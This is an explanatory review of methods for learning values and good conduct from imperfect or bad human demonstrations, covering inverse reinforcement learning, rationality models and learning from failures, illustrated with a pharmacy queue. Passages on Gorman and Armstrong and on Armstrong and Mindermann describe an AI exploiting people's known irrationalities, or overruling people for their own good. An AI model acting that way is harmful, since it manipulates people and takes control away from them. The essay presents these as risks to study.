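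### Five questions for an expert

*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats each person's record as a mixture of moves from the same good policy and the same bad policy, and does not assume that bad conduct is random. It calls the share of good moves the person's expertise. A program learns to predict who made each move, and a move typical of people with high expertise is probably good. The program starts with random estimates of expertise, uses them to score the moves, re-estimates each person's expertise from the scores, and repeats this many times. A robot then practises with the scores as its reward, while the program keeps correcting them.

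This process can sort moves into two groups, but it may label the bad group as good. The researchers therefore have an expert check five moves, and swap the groups if most of the labels are wrong. In a test with a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, checking one move worked about as well as checking five.

The harder of their two main experiments had six simulated demonstrators, each of whom supplied 5,000 moves. Only 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's moves came from a fully trained program, and the rest came from an early version of it. The average rewards were:

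| Simulated robot | Plain copying | Method of Beliaev and colleagues | Method of Pan and colleagues | Imitating only the good moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,473 | 1,377 | 5,932 | 5,542 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,754 | 3,768 | 7,335 | 9,194 |
| Swimmer | 28 | 34 | 195 | 244 |
| Walker2d | 437 | 605 | 2,962 | 3,533 |

The last column is for a method that received only the good moves, which a learner normally could not pick out. The first two methods don't let the robot practise, which puts them at a disadvantage. But a rival method that let it practise while treating every move as good scored only 1,440 on Ant, so sorting the moves helped.

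Pan and colleagues also helped the program by telling it what share of the moves was good. On Ant, when they told it 20% instead of the correct 10%, its reward fell from 5,932 to 1,757. Telling it 5% did almost no harm. A designer who does not know how much of the record is good should therefore guess low.

Nobody knows what share of a town's conduct is good, and a designer who guessed low might keep very little of it. The method also assumes that all customers share one bad policy, whereas real customers fail in different ways. If they all push in equally often, their records do not differ in the way the program needs. Asking five questions takes little effort, but the answers determine which half of the record the robot treats as good. An expert can judge whether a leg moved well, but the answer to whether the feverish man should go first may depend on which expert is chosen.

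### Weighting the record by a trusted set

A designer may have a few demonstrations from someone she trusts and thousands from strangers. She can train a classifier to tell the two apart, then give more weight to strangers' actions that resemble the trusted person's. If the classifier is trained on equal amounts of both and gives a stranger's action a probability d of coming from the trusted set, a suitable weight for that action is d/(1 − d).

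Suppose the trusted person queues on 95% of visits and the strangers on 40%. Queueing then gets a weight of about 2.4 and pushing in about 0.08. After weighting, queueing makes up 95% of the strangers' record too. Weighting corrects for the strangers' mostly bad behavior, which pooling the records could not do. It also gives the robot many more examples of how people queue than the trusted person alone provides. But the robot will be no better than the trusted person, and the weights are guesses in situations she never met.

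Choosing the trusted set raises the same problems as choosing exemplars. Beliaev and Pedarsani call it unrealistic to require expert demonstrations, and some recent methods build their reference set in other ways.

In *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues, 2026), a robot gives more weight to demonstrated movements that resemble ones it has already made, so it mostly ignores those its body cannot perform. As it improves, it learns from more of the demonstrations. In a simulated task in which a point moved towards a goal, this method raised the success rate from 15% to 90% when some demonstrations were too fast, and from 50% to 100% when some followed paths the point could not manage. The method resembles Zagzebski's advice that a beginner should imitate someone only somewhat better.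 But it selects movements by whether the robot can perform them, so it would not filter out bad behaviour that the robot is able to copy, such as pushing into a queue.

*Good in Bad (GiB)* (Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that first marks as good the demonstrations whose actions, path and final state agree with most of the others. It then divides every demonstration into subtasks, such as picking up a coffee pod and putting it in the machine, and measures how far each subtask is from the good examples of it. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which gives a difference more weight where the good examples vary little. The program discards the subtasks that are furthest away, so if a demonstrator fumbles the pod but closes the lid properly, it still keeps the lid-closing.

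For the simulated tests, the researchers combined demonstrations by one expert with demonstrations by five people aged 31 to 61 who had no technical background and were not asked to make mistakes. A robot trained on all the demonstrations succeeded 65% of the time, averaged over four tasks. Discarding whole demonstrations raised the average to 71%, and discarding only bad subtasks raised it to 73%. The difference between the two methods is too small to show that dividing the demonstrations into subtasks helped.

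The gap was much larger on a real robot that had to put a piece of broccoli in a drawer and close the drawer. Two of the researchers recorded 40 good demonstrations and 20 in which they imitated common mistakes. The robot completed the task in 15% of attempts when it learned from all 60, in 45% when the program discarded whole demonstrations and in 70% when it discarded only subtasks. It also succeeded in only 15% of attempts when it learned from just the 40 good demonstrations, so the good parts of the bad ones may have been valuable. But the researchers ran only 20 attempts for each unfiltered set, compared with 40 for each filtered one, so chance may also explain part of the gap.

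Sojib and colleagues state that they assume good demonstrations outnumber bad ones. That is reasonable for careful people using an unfamiliar robot. But in a pharmacy where most customers jump the queue, the same program would discard the visits in which someone waited their turn.

Even when most people behave well, this kind of filter can mistake unusual good conduct for an error. In one coffee-making demonstration, the distance peaked when the robot nudged a fallen pod upright, because few demonstrations included anything similar. The robot was recovering from a mistake, and Sojib and colleagues hope to extend their method to recognise and use such recoveries. In the pharmacy, a customer who realises she has pushed in, apologises and goes to the back would also look unusual, as would one who gives her place to the feverish man.

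## Can a learner tell a person's mistakes from their values?

Some of the pharmacy's customers queue on only 30% of visits. If each minute of waiting costs them one point, the exponential formula implies that they value honesty at 3.2 points. That figure assumes that they weigh waiting correctly. They might instead value honesty at 6.2 points, like the customers who queue on 90% of visits, but get so impatient in the shop that each minute counts for 1.76 points when they choose. Queueing takes four minutes longer than pushing in, so the log-odds of queueing are:

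- 3.2 − 4, or about −0.8, if they value honesty at 3.2 and act on it
- 6.2 − 4 × 1.76, or about −0.8, if they value it at 6.2 and overweight waiting

A million more visits with the same queue would fit both explanations equally well. Yet a robot that adopts a value of 3.2 pushes in, while one that adopts 6.2 waits its turn.

A robot can learn more by watching a shorter queue, but only up to a point. When pushing in saves only one minute, customers who value honesty at 3.2 queue about 90% of the time, and impatient ones who value it at 6.2 queue about 99% of the time. But seeing 99% wouldn't prove that the customers are impatient. They may really value a minute saved at 1.76 points, perhaps because someone is waiting for them in a cold car. They would then behave exactly like the impatient customers at every length of queue, but pushing in to save four minutes would be the right choice by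 their own standards. Varying the wait therefore shows how much waiting influences people's choices, but can't show whether that influence is a mistake.

To tell a person's mistakes from their values, the robot needs a rationality model, which is an assumption about how the person's values lead to choices, including mistaken ones.

### Any values can explain any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot determine both a person's values and their rationality. They describe a person as a reward function R and a rationality model p that turns R into a policy π. The observer knows π in every possible situation and looks for pairs of p and R that satisfy p(R) = π. Every reward function belongs to such a pair, because some p produces π whatever R is. For example, a customer who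 always queues might want to push in, but have a mind that makes her queue regardless of what she wants.

The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. By this measure, three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- The customer wants nothing and follows π out of habit.
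- At every moment, she wants to do exactly what π prescribes, and does it.
- At every moment, she wants to avoid exactly what π prescribes, and always picks the worst option.

Applying the planner p to the reward R produces the policy π, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. Each absurd explanation needs only a few more lines than that program. A realistic one probably needs many more, because it has to specify the strength of each bias. For example, Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. They argue that realistic explanations are longer but don't prove it, and the comparison assumes a reasonable programming language.

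Another of their results does not depend on that argument. If we reverse the sign of every reward in a realistic explanation and assume the person pursues the opposite of what she wants, her predicted behaviour stays the same and the program describing her is hardly any longer. An observer who relies on simplicity therefore cannot tell a customer who values honesty from one who hates it but fails at being dishonest.

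Watching perfect demonstrators in more varied environments can reduce the ambiguity about their rewards. That cannot help here, because π already covers every situation. The theorem does not show that learning values is hopeless, since nobody seriously believes that the customer is completely incompetent. People often agree about one another's mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which are not learned from observation alone.

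### Assumptions, regret and commitments

A learner that assumes people are fairly good at getting what they want also needs an assumption about their values, for example that these stay the same from one visit to the next. Assuming competence alone rules out the customer who always picks the worst option, but it favours the one who wants exactly what she does, because she never makes a mistake. It would also lead the robot to conclude that the impatient customers' minutes really are worth 1.76 points.

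What people say can help too. If the customers who push in often say afterwards that they wish they had waited, the robot has some reason to think they value honesty at more than 3.2. But speech is also behaviour, so the theorem covers it, and the robot has to assume that what people say in hindsight is a more reliable guide to their values than what they do at the counter. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions can change what people say about their values, so the robot should treat such reports with caution but not ignore them. Regret is more convincing when it involves a sacrifice, as when a customer gives up her place and goes to the back.

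People who foresee their own weakness provide another kind of evidence. In work by Evans and colleagues, a simulated walker takes a longer route to a vegetarian café to avoid passing a donut shop. If she simply preferred donuts, she would stop for one, and if they did not tempt her, she would take the shorter route. Similarly, a customer who asks the pharmacist not to serve her if she jumps the queue probably does not regard her impatience as one of her values.

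An observer might also look at how someone reached a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and decides to call Bob's bet. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is stronger. These wishes are opposites, but both lead her to call. An observer could tell from her calculation which wish she had, if they knew what each part of it stood for.

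### Writing the bias into the model

Evans and colleagues had a program consider many possible people, each with values, beliefs about which restaurants are open, a level of randomness and a rate of hyperbolic discounting. Only some of these people foresee that they will give in to temptation. The program calculates how probable the observed walk is for each possible person, then applies Bayes' rule to infer values, beliefs and weaknesses together.

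In one test, a walker ate at a donut chain twice and took the long way to the vegetarian café once. The program estimated a 59% probability that she preferred the café. A version that did not model temptation inferred that she preferred donuts and treated the detour as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% said she preferred the café, with a margin of error of seven percentage points. The program's answer was close to theirs, but they were almost evenly split. They were also guessing, so the match does not show that the program was right.

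The program can find only the weaknesses its designers thought of. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who expects a paper to take two weeks and starts a month ahead, but still misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A program that modeled only hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the paper so that she could write it again.

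Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the bias from data. They trained a neural network to predict how a demonstrator turns rewards into moves, then worked backwards from moves to rewards. They assumed the demonstrator plans the same way in similar tasks. They needed a further assumption because of the reversed-sign problem, so they gave one version the true rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 tasks and started another from a network that planned almost perfectly.

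They tested this on 12 simulated demonstrators moving around grids. Some were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted, and half had added random noise. The score is the share of the maximum reward that an agent would earn by planning perfectly for the inferred rewards.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assume perfect choice | 67.0% |
| Assume noisy but unbiased choice | 79.7% |
| Learn the bias, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
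| Learn the bias, starting from near-perfect planning | 86.4% |
| Learn the bias, with neither kind of help | 2.6% |

The last row shows how much the extra assumption matters in practice. The network also planned imprecisely. With a perfect demonstrator, the network that knew some rewards scored about 87%, while an exact planner scored 98.1%. The exact planner assumed that demonstrators choose almost perfectly, yet it still scored 96% with an easily tempted demonstrator who had no added noise, better than either learning method. Shah and colleagues suggest that demonstrators like this usually reached the most rewarding square in the end, which revealed where it was. Customers who give in to temptation on 70% of visits reveal less about what they value.

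### When a weakness reveals a value

Knowing someone's weakness can make their values easier to infer. Suppose the robot knows that a customer would feel between 5 and 12 points of shame an hour after pushing into a queue, and that pushing in saves her 4 points immediately. If she were perfectly rational, she would queue however much shame in that range she would feel, so the robot would learn nothing from watching her. If the robot knows she is weak-willed and gives half weight to anything an hour away, it can learn from a single visit whether her shame is below 8, in which case she pushes in, or above 8, in which case she queues.

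But if the robot assumes that she is rational apart from random slips, watching her push in repeatedly will leave it worse off than not watching her at all, because it will become almost certain that her shame is close to 5 points when it could be 7.9.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found both effects in simulations. They generated 20 small decision problems with 64 possible reward functions and simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, such as optimism, loss aversion and short-sightedness. When the learner knew the exact bias, every kind except loss aversion led to better inferences than perfect rationality did, at some strength of the bias. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whichever of four reward functions she had, so the learner found out almost nothing about which one it was. A driver who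 planned only three steps ahead provided about half the information needed to identify the right one.

When the learner wrongly assumed noisy rationality, its conclusions could be worse than its initial guesses. Assuming the right kind of bias was often enough, even if the assumed strength was wrong. This is encouraging for a designer who knows that customers are impatient but not how impatient they are. Chan and colleagues used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true reward function, so they could not have checked the learner's answers against it.

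A learner could also misuse what it knows about people's weaknesses. For example, a pharmacy could sell places at the front of the queue to customers just as their impatience peaks. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) modelled a recommendation system and concluded that knowing people's irrationalities makes an AI more dangerous than knowing their values does. They therefore recommend learning values directly, rather than learning biases first and then deducing values from behaviour. This is sensible where people can be asked, but a robot that only watches has to assume something about their biases.

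### How wrong can the model be?

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows which errors the standard rationality models tolerate when data are unlimited. A learner that assumes perfect choice has no guarantee if that assumption is wrong in any way. A learner that assumes the exponential formula still identifies the best conduct as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other in every situation. Customers who value honesty at 6.2 but queue on 30% of visits break this condition, so the learner draws the wrong conclusion about them. To rank all possible policies correctly, this learner can be wrong only about how random the person's choices are.

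None of the standard models can guarantee the right answer if the learner is wrong about how actions lead to results or how much the person discounts the future. Even a small error in the discount rate can greatly change the learner's estimate of what the person values. Suppose a customer jumps the queue on half her visits, which gains her 4 points at once and causes shame an hour later. The shame must be as bad as losing about 7.3 points if she discounts the future by 1% a minute, or about 13.4 points if she discounts it by 2%.

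That analysis counted an inferred reward function as either right or wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the size of the error on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the inferred and true reward functions rank all policies alike. They concluded that a very slightly wrong rationality model can lead to very large errors.

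Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They agree that some small biases can cause arbitrarily large errors. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the rationality model, so better models of people would reliably give better estimates of their values. Skalse and Abate object to this measure of error because rewards of +0.01 and −0.01 for honesty are numerically close but lead to opposite conduct. They also note that the analysis assumes a single reward function fits the data best, which is seldom true. A designer therefore cannot rely on a nearly correct model without checking that those assumptions hold.

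### Results from 2026

According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey that draws on economics, an observer cannot infer a person's rewards, beliefs and discount rate all at once from choices alone. But if the reward is known, as when a player gets one point for winning a game and nothing for losing, the observer can sometimes infer the player's beliefs.

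Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider people who are still finding out how to get what they want. If the observer assumes only that the average amount by which their choices fall short of the best ones shrinks towards zero over time, it can learn which action is best for them by guessing that it was their most recent one, but not how strongly they prefer it. A newcomer who gives up pushing in after a week has shown that she prefers queueing, but not whether she prefers it by 1 point or 100. The method fails if people never improve, which may be true of weak-willed customers.

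*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies people who choose repeatedly between options that may succeed or fail. If someone perceives half her failures as successes, an option that works 40% of the time seems to her to work 70% of the time, so she chooses exactly as an unbiased person would if it really worked 70% of the time. Classifiers that saw up to 800 of each person's choices did no better than chance at telling the biased person from the unbiased one. An observer who could also see the real results learned to distinguish them, so a robot should observe the results of people's choices as well as the choices themselves.

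Intervening can expose confirmation bias, in which people discount bad results more heavily the surer they are. In simulations by Biechy and colleagues, an observer made an option fail repeatedly. Unbiased people gave it up, while biased ones kept choosing it. Telling most of them apart took 16 rounds when the observer forced people to keep trying the option, and 27 when it let them choose freely. Biechy and colleagues consider even 16 failures in a row far too disruptive for real users, and say that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited. Real people might also stick with an option out of habit rather than bias.

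The same problem affects language models, which developers train partly on people's judgements of their answers. One response is to lower the assumed rationality of judgements that are likely to be biased, so that they count for less. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) criticises earlier methods for doing this to every judgement in a given scenario, which also discounts the judgements of people who avoided the bias. Adjusting each judgement separately is fairer, but the developer still has to decide which ones reflect a bias.

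### Is a moral fault an error or a value?

Economists face a version of this question when someone's preferences change. According to *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024), the original preferences seem the better measure of a person's welfare if the change comes from giving in to temptation, and the new ones seem better if it comes from new circumstances, such as illness or parenthood. A customer who has started to push in may be growing impatient or may have a sick child at home, and the robot would need to know about the child to tell which.

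The ill-intentioned customer has not made an error in this sense, because he knows the facts and would defend his conduct when calm. If a designer assumed that he values honesty but is bad at acting on it, the theorem guarantees that some rationality model would make this assumption fit his behavior. The robot would then be learning the designer's ethics and attributing them to the customer.

The customer herself is the obvious person to decide whether she made a mistake, especially if she gives something up by disowning what she did. But she may change her mind. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument, as well as evidence that ideas of rationality differ between cultures. The people she pushes past also have a claim to decide, since they each lose a minute whether she acted from impatience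 or indifference.

Treating a person's conduct as an error can also do harm. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a robot that served an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would take control away from that person. A robot should therefore need better evidence to overrule a customer for her own good than to remind her that there is a queue.

The robot can act without being certain what the customers value. Suppose it thinks the customers who queue on 30% of visits are equally likely to value honesty at 3.2 or 6.2 minutes. The average is 4.7, which is more than the four minutes it would save by pushing in, so it queues. It would push in only if it gave 3.2 a probability above about 72%. Watching more visits with the same queue cannot change that probability, so whether the robot queues depends on the probability its designer sets.

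## What can be learned from conduct known to be wrong?

So far the robot has had to work out for itself which visits went wrong. Suppose the pharmacist now goes through its recordings and marks those visits. In one, a woman tried to give her place to the feverish man, but she spoke so quietly that he didn't hear, and she went first after all. In another, the ill-intentioned customer pushed in and got his medicine early. Her aim was good and his was bad, so the robot should finish what she started but not finish or improve on what he did.

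Lee, Choi and Oh draw the same distinction in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Leveraged Gaussian Processes*. They point out that a failed demonstration may still contain desirable behaviour, so it is a poor guide to what not to do. Many researchers call both kinds of demonstration "failures", so readers have to check which kind an experiment used.

### Toddlers who finish what an adult started

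Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, tested whether 18-month-olds copy what an adult does or what the adult is trying to do. He used five specially made toys, including a dumbbell that came apart when someone pulled hard on both ends. Ten children watched an adult pull it apart. Another ten watched the adult try three times and fail because his hand kept slipping off one end. The adult didn't say he had failed or show it in his face. There were also two control groups of ten. One saw no demonstration, and the other saw an adult handle the toys with no particular aim.

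Each child then had 20 seconds with each toy. Children who had seen only failures performed the intended act in 40 of 50 trials, compared with 38 of 50 for children who had seen it done properly, and 12 and 10 for the control groups. The children who had seen failures were about as quick as those who had seen the act completed, and did not seem to need trial and error.

In a second experiment with 60 other children, a mechanical device with pincers made the same pulling and slipping movements. Of the children who watched a person fail, 60% pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with only 10% of those who watched the machine. Most children therefore did not infer the act from the movements alone.

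A robot trained by behavioural cloning on the failed attempts would learn to let its hand slip. The toddlers did better because they worked out the aim, but a learner can do that without judging whether the aim is right. If a shoplifter drops the bottle he is trying to steal, a learner who completes his attempt will steal the bottle. None of the aims in Meltzoff's experiments was wrong, so the results don't show whether toddlers would refuse to complete one that was.

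### Robots that learn only from failures

Grollman and Billard (2012), in *Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations*, tried to give robots a similar ability. They assumed that a robot should not repeat a failed attempt but should look for success nearby, and further away where people's attempts differed more.

A robot that learns from successes can fit a bell curve to the speeds people used at each point in a movement and then use the average. For failures, Grollman and Billard replaced the bell curve with what they call a donut distribution:

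D(x) = 2 × (wide bell curve) − (narrow bell curve)

Both curves are centred on the average of the failed attempts. If the narrow curve has half the standard deviation of the wide one, the two terms cancel at the centre, so the robot never repeats the average failure. The most likely speeds are then about one standard deviation of the wide curve above or below that average. Where people's attempts agreed closely, the dip at the centre mostly disappears and the robot acts much as they did.

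The robot had to flip a foam block so that it stood on end and, in a second task, launch a ball into a basket with a catapult. In both tasks, it started from two failed human attempts and received no score for its own attempts. It succeeded after an average of 4.2 attempts with the block and 6.7 with the basket, although random movements would have been unlikely to work. These are good results for so little data, but both tasks involved only one joint.

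The method did worse on simulated tasks with up to four settings to get right, such as the speed and angle of a minigolf shot. Searching near the person's last attempt generally worked better. On one of the hardest tasks, with data from one person, that approach took 335 trials on average, while avoiding all the earlier failures took 6,547. Avoiding failures was faster for only one of six people. Grollman and Billard conclude that people improve as they go and are good guides to where success lies, and that the robot needs someone to tell it whether its own attempts are getting better.

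The failures were useful mainly because the people were aiming at the right thing. A queue-jumper is not, so searching close to the queue-jumper's conduct would only lead the robot to push in at a slightly different place. The robot also needs to know when to stop searching, and good conduct in a queue has no sign as obvious as a block standing up.

### Matching good conduct and moving away from bad

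A learner with both good and bad examples can use inverse reinforcement learning on both. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (2016), extend maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Their version still matches the good demonstrators' average feature totals, but it also moves the policy's averages away from those of the failures:

maximise H(π) + Σ θₖzₖ − (λ/2) Σ θₖ²

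subject to μₖ(π) = μₖ(good) and μₖ(π) − μₖ(bad) = zₖ for every feature k

H(π) is the randomness of the policy π, and μₖ is the average total of feature k. The gap between the policy and the failures on that feature is zₖ, and θₖ is the weight on that gap. The constant λ stops those weights from growing too large. In the solution, each feature's weight in the reward function is the sum of two parts. The first rises while the robot shows less of the feature than the good demonstrators do, and falls while it shows more. The second is

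(μₖ(π) − μₖ(bad)) / λ

Suppose the bad customers pass four people per visit on average, the robot currently passes one, and λ is 10. The second part is then (1 − 4)/10, so the failures add a penalty of 0.3 points for each person passed.

But the bad customers, like the good ones, paid for their medicine. If the robot pays on only half of its early visits, the same formula gives (0.5 − 1)/10, a penalty of 0.05 points for paying. The good examples encourage paying, and once the robot always pays, this penalty disappears. Shiarlis and colleagues start with a large λ, so that the failures hardly count at first, and then lower it gradually. This also keeps the weights from swinging back and forth.

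They first tested the method on a grid where a robot had to reach a target without hitting a moving obstacle. They varied what the demonstrators wanted:

| Good demonstrators | Bad demonstrators |
|---|---|
| Reach the target and avoid the obstacle | Hit the obstacle |
| Reach the target and avoid the obstacle | Reach the target and hit the obstacle |
| Reach the target | Hit the obstacle |

In all three cases, the robot did better by the good demonstrators' standards than one that used ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. It was also better at avoiding what the bad demonstrators wanted, but only in the third case, because there the good demonstrators gave no sign that the obstacle mattered. Bad examples are especially useful for learning things that good examples don't reveal.

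Shiarlis and colleagues then used data from a telepresence robot, which carries a video call around a room. They recorded 47 runs in which an expert drove the robot towards one person while politely avoiding another. For safety, they made the 59 bad runs in a simulator, deliberately running into people, following them or standing too close. The method again clearly outperformed ordinary inverse reinforcement learning by the good standard, and the two methods did about equally well by the bad one. But the researchers had inferred both standards from the runs by ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, and no one who met the robot judged its behaviour. The experiment does show that researchers can easily produce examples of rude behaviour in a simulator, without subjecting anyone to it.

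### Is a bad person the opposite of a good one?

Lee and colleagues go further and treat a thoroughly bad demonstrator as someone who wants exactly the opposite of what an expert wants. They give each demonstrator a proficiency l between −1 and +1. The correlation they assume between two demonstrators' reward functions includes the factor

cos(π|l₁ − l₂|/2)

where π is the number 3.14…, not a policy. For an expert with l = 1 and someone with l = 0.5, the factor is about 0.71. For an expert and someone with l = 0, it is zero, so the second person's conduct reveals nothing about the expert's values. For l = −1 it is −1, so a perfect villain is as informative as a perfect expert.

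A bad demonstrator also goes to places that an expert avoids. On a simulated grid with rewarding and penalised squares, Lee and colleagues recovered the rewards more accurately from a mixture of good and bad demonstrations than an existing method did from the same number of good ones. The bad demonstrators were programs that maximised the reverse of the true reward, exactly as the new method assumes.

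Few wrongdoers want the opposite of what good people want. The ill-intentioned customer loses a point per minute, like everyone else, and puts no weight on honesty. If the robot reverses his values, it gains a point for every minute it waits and still puts no weight on honesty, so it would stay in the shop as long as possible and never collect the prescription. Lee and colleagues' model suits a saboteur, who wants things to go wrong, better than a queue-jumper, who shares most of his aims with the people he pushes past.

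### Good squared over bad

A learner can also compare good and bad conduct directly, without modelling the wrongdoer's values. Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, present a method called ContraDICE, which looks for the policy that minimises

D(robot ‖ good) − α D(robot ‖ bad)

D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here applied to how often each action occurs in each state. The first term makes the robot act more like the good demonstrators, and the second makes it act less like the bad ones. The designer chooses α, which sets how much the bad examples count.

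For a single decision, let p be the robot's probability of an action, and let g and b be how often good and bad people take it. The objective is then

Σ p [(1 − α) ln p − ln g + α ln b]

and the best p is proportional to (g/bᵅ)^(1/(1−α)). With α = 0 this is just g, so the robot copies the good people. With α = 0.5 it is g²/b, which gives these results in the pharmacy:

| Action | Good customers | Bad customers | g²/b | Robot |
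|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.66 |
| Ask to go first | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| Push in | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.014 | 0.005 |

Even the good customers push in on one visit in ten, and a robot that copied them would do the same. A robot that also learns from the bad examples pushes in only about once in 190 visits. Comparing good and bad examples can therefore make a learner better than its best teachers, provided that the teachers' lapses resemble what bad people usually do.

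The value of α must not exceed 1. Below 1, the objective is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, so a program that keeps moving downhill will reach the lowest point. At exactly 1, only the ratio of g to b matters. Queueing and asking are both three times as common among good customers as among bad ones, so they tie and the robot may do either. Above 1, the bowl turns upside down. Every policy of always taking the same action, including always pushing in, then becomes a low point where the program could get stuck. Hoang and colleagues prove that the objective is convex up to 1, though their main training formula works only below 1.

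The formula also gives more weight to actions that are rare among bad people, whatever the reason they are rare. Suppose the bad customers ask to go first on 1% of visits instead of 10%, and push in on 79%, because they don't care whether anyone agrees. The good customers behave as before, but the robot now asks to go first on 83% of visits and queues on only 17%. If the bad customers in the record never asked, the formula would make the robot ask on every visit.

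A smaller α reduces this problem but gives up some of the benefit. With α = 0.1, the robot asks on 37% of visits, but pushes in on about 7%. The problem is worse when there are few bad examples, because many harmless actions will be missing from them by chance.

Hoang and colleagues tested ContraDICE on 18 datasets from nine simulated robot tasks, such as running and opening a door. For each dataset, the learner had one good demonstration, 10 or 25 bad ones and a large unlabelled set that contained some expert runs. On a scale where random movement scores 0 and a reference expert scores 100, ContraDICE averaged 94.1. It averaged 78.8 without the bad demonstrations, and the best rival method, which did not use bad demonstrations, averaged 56.6.

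The bad examples clearly helped, but partly by showing the learner which unlabelled runs to discount, since most of these runs came from the same source as the bad examples. In the running and walking tasks, the bad demonstrators were programs that moved at random or had only partly learned the task. Their conduct was unskilled rather than immoral, so the results show that contrasting good and bad examples can teach skill but leave open how well it would teach morals. Hoang and colleagues also assume that the labels are correct.

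### Avoiding the bad without an example of the good

*UNIQ* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2024), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, uses no labelled good set. It trains a policy to be as different as possible from the undesirable demonstrations. The program learns a reward function that gives those demonstrations low scores, then copies actions from a large unlabelled set, giving more weight to actions expected to lead to more reward. The unlabelled set contains both safe and unsafe runs, so the learner sees good conduct without being told which runs are good.

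They tested UNIQ on simulated robots that earned points for a task and incurred costs for unsafe behaviour. A run counted as undesirable if its total cost exceeded a limit. These are the results for the easiest version of four tasks, compared with plain copying of the unlabelled set:

| Task | Points, copying | Points, UNIQ | Cost, copying | Cost, UNIQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Goal | 26.8 | 20.7 | 42.7 | 23.5 |
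| Car-Goal | 32.0 | 21.0 | 43.4 | 15.4 |
| Point-Button | 25.9 | 8.8 | 92.9 | 12.2 |
| Car-Button | 14.1 | 2.3 | 132.3 | 35.9 |

UNIQ had the lowest safety cost of the methods tested. In another comparison, its cost was lower than that of a program that copied only the safe runs, so UNIQ learned something about danger from the bad examples that it did not learn from the good ones. But it lost most of the points on the two button tasks. The researchers explain that avoiding undesired actions left the robot with no high-scoring options.

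The unsafe runs had usually earned more points than the safe ones, so avoiding them also meant avoiding much of what worked. The researchers acknowledge that an undesirable run can contain good actions, but they leave extracting those actions to future work.

A bad example rules out an act without showing which act is right. Suppose there are ten ways to behave and only one is right. One good example identifies it, whereas one bad example still leaves nine possibilities. If instead only one of the ten is wrong, a single bad example identifies it, while a robot that saw only good examples would have to watch all nine acceptable acts before it could guess that the tenth was forbidden. Bad examples are therefore well suited to teaching prohibitions, such as not reading other people's prescriptions. They are much less useful for teaching a robot to comfort a frightened customer, because there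 are many ways to get that wrong.

### Goofus and Gallant

Since the 1940s, the American children's magazine *Highlights* has published a comic strip that contrasts two boys in everyday situations. Gallant always behaves properly, while Goofus always behaves badly. In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017 and replaced the boys' names with pronouns. They trained several programs on half of the sentences to tell Gallant's behaviour from Goofus's, and tested them on the other half.

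The best program, a version of the language model BERT, was right 90.8% of the time, up from 61.4% before it was trained on the strip. Twenty people who judged its sentences agreed with the strip only 81.8% of the time, so the program's score measures how well it learned this strip's standards rather than how well it understands right and wrong.

Frazier and colleagues then tested the programs on two other kinds of story. One set came from *Plotto*, a 1928 book of plot ideas for writers, and the other from summaries of science fiction films and shows. A program that always gave the more common label would get a score equal to that label's share of the sentences, which is worked out here from the published error rates.

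| Stories | Always giving the commoner answer | Best program without further training | Best program after training on these stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Plotto* | 74% | 74.1% | 83.8% |
| Science fiction | 63% | 73.1% | 87.4% |

On *Plotto*, the program trained on the comic was no more accurate than one that always gave the same answer. It could still tell the two kinds of behaviour apart somewhat, since its answers correlated with the raters' at 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It did better on science fiction, with a correlation of 0.43, but that was still far below the 0.82 that the best program achieved on the comic itself.

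The tests were also easier than ordinary moral judgement. Five people labelled each sentence, and the researchers discarded sentences on which the raters disagreed too much, 38% of those from *Plotto* and 44% of those from the science fiction. The researchers had also asked the raters to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising, which is closer to asking what people usually do than what they ought to do.

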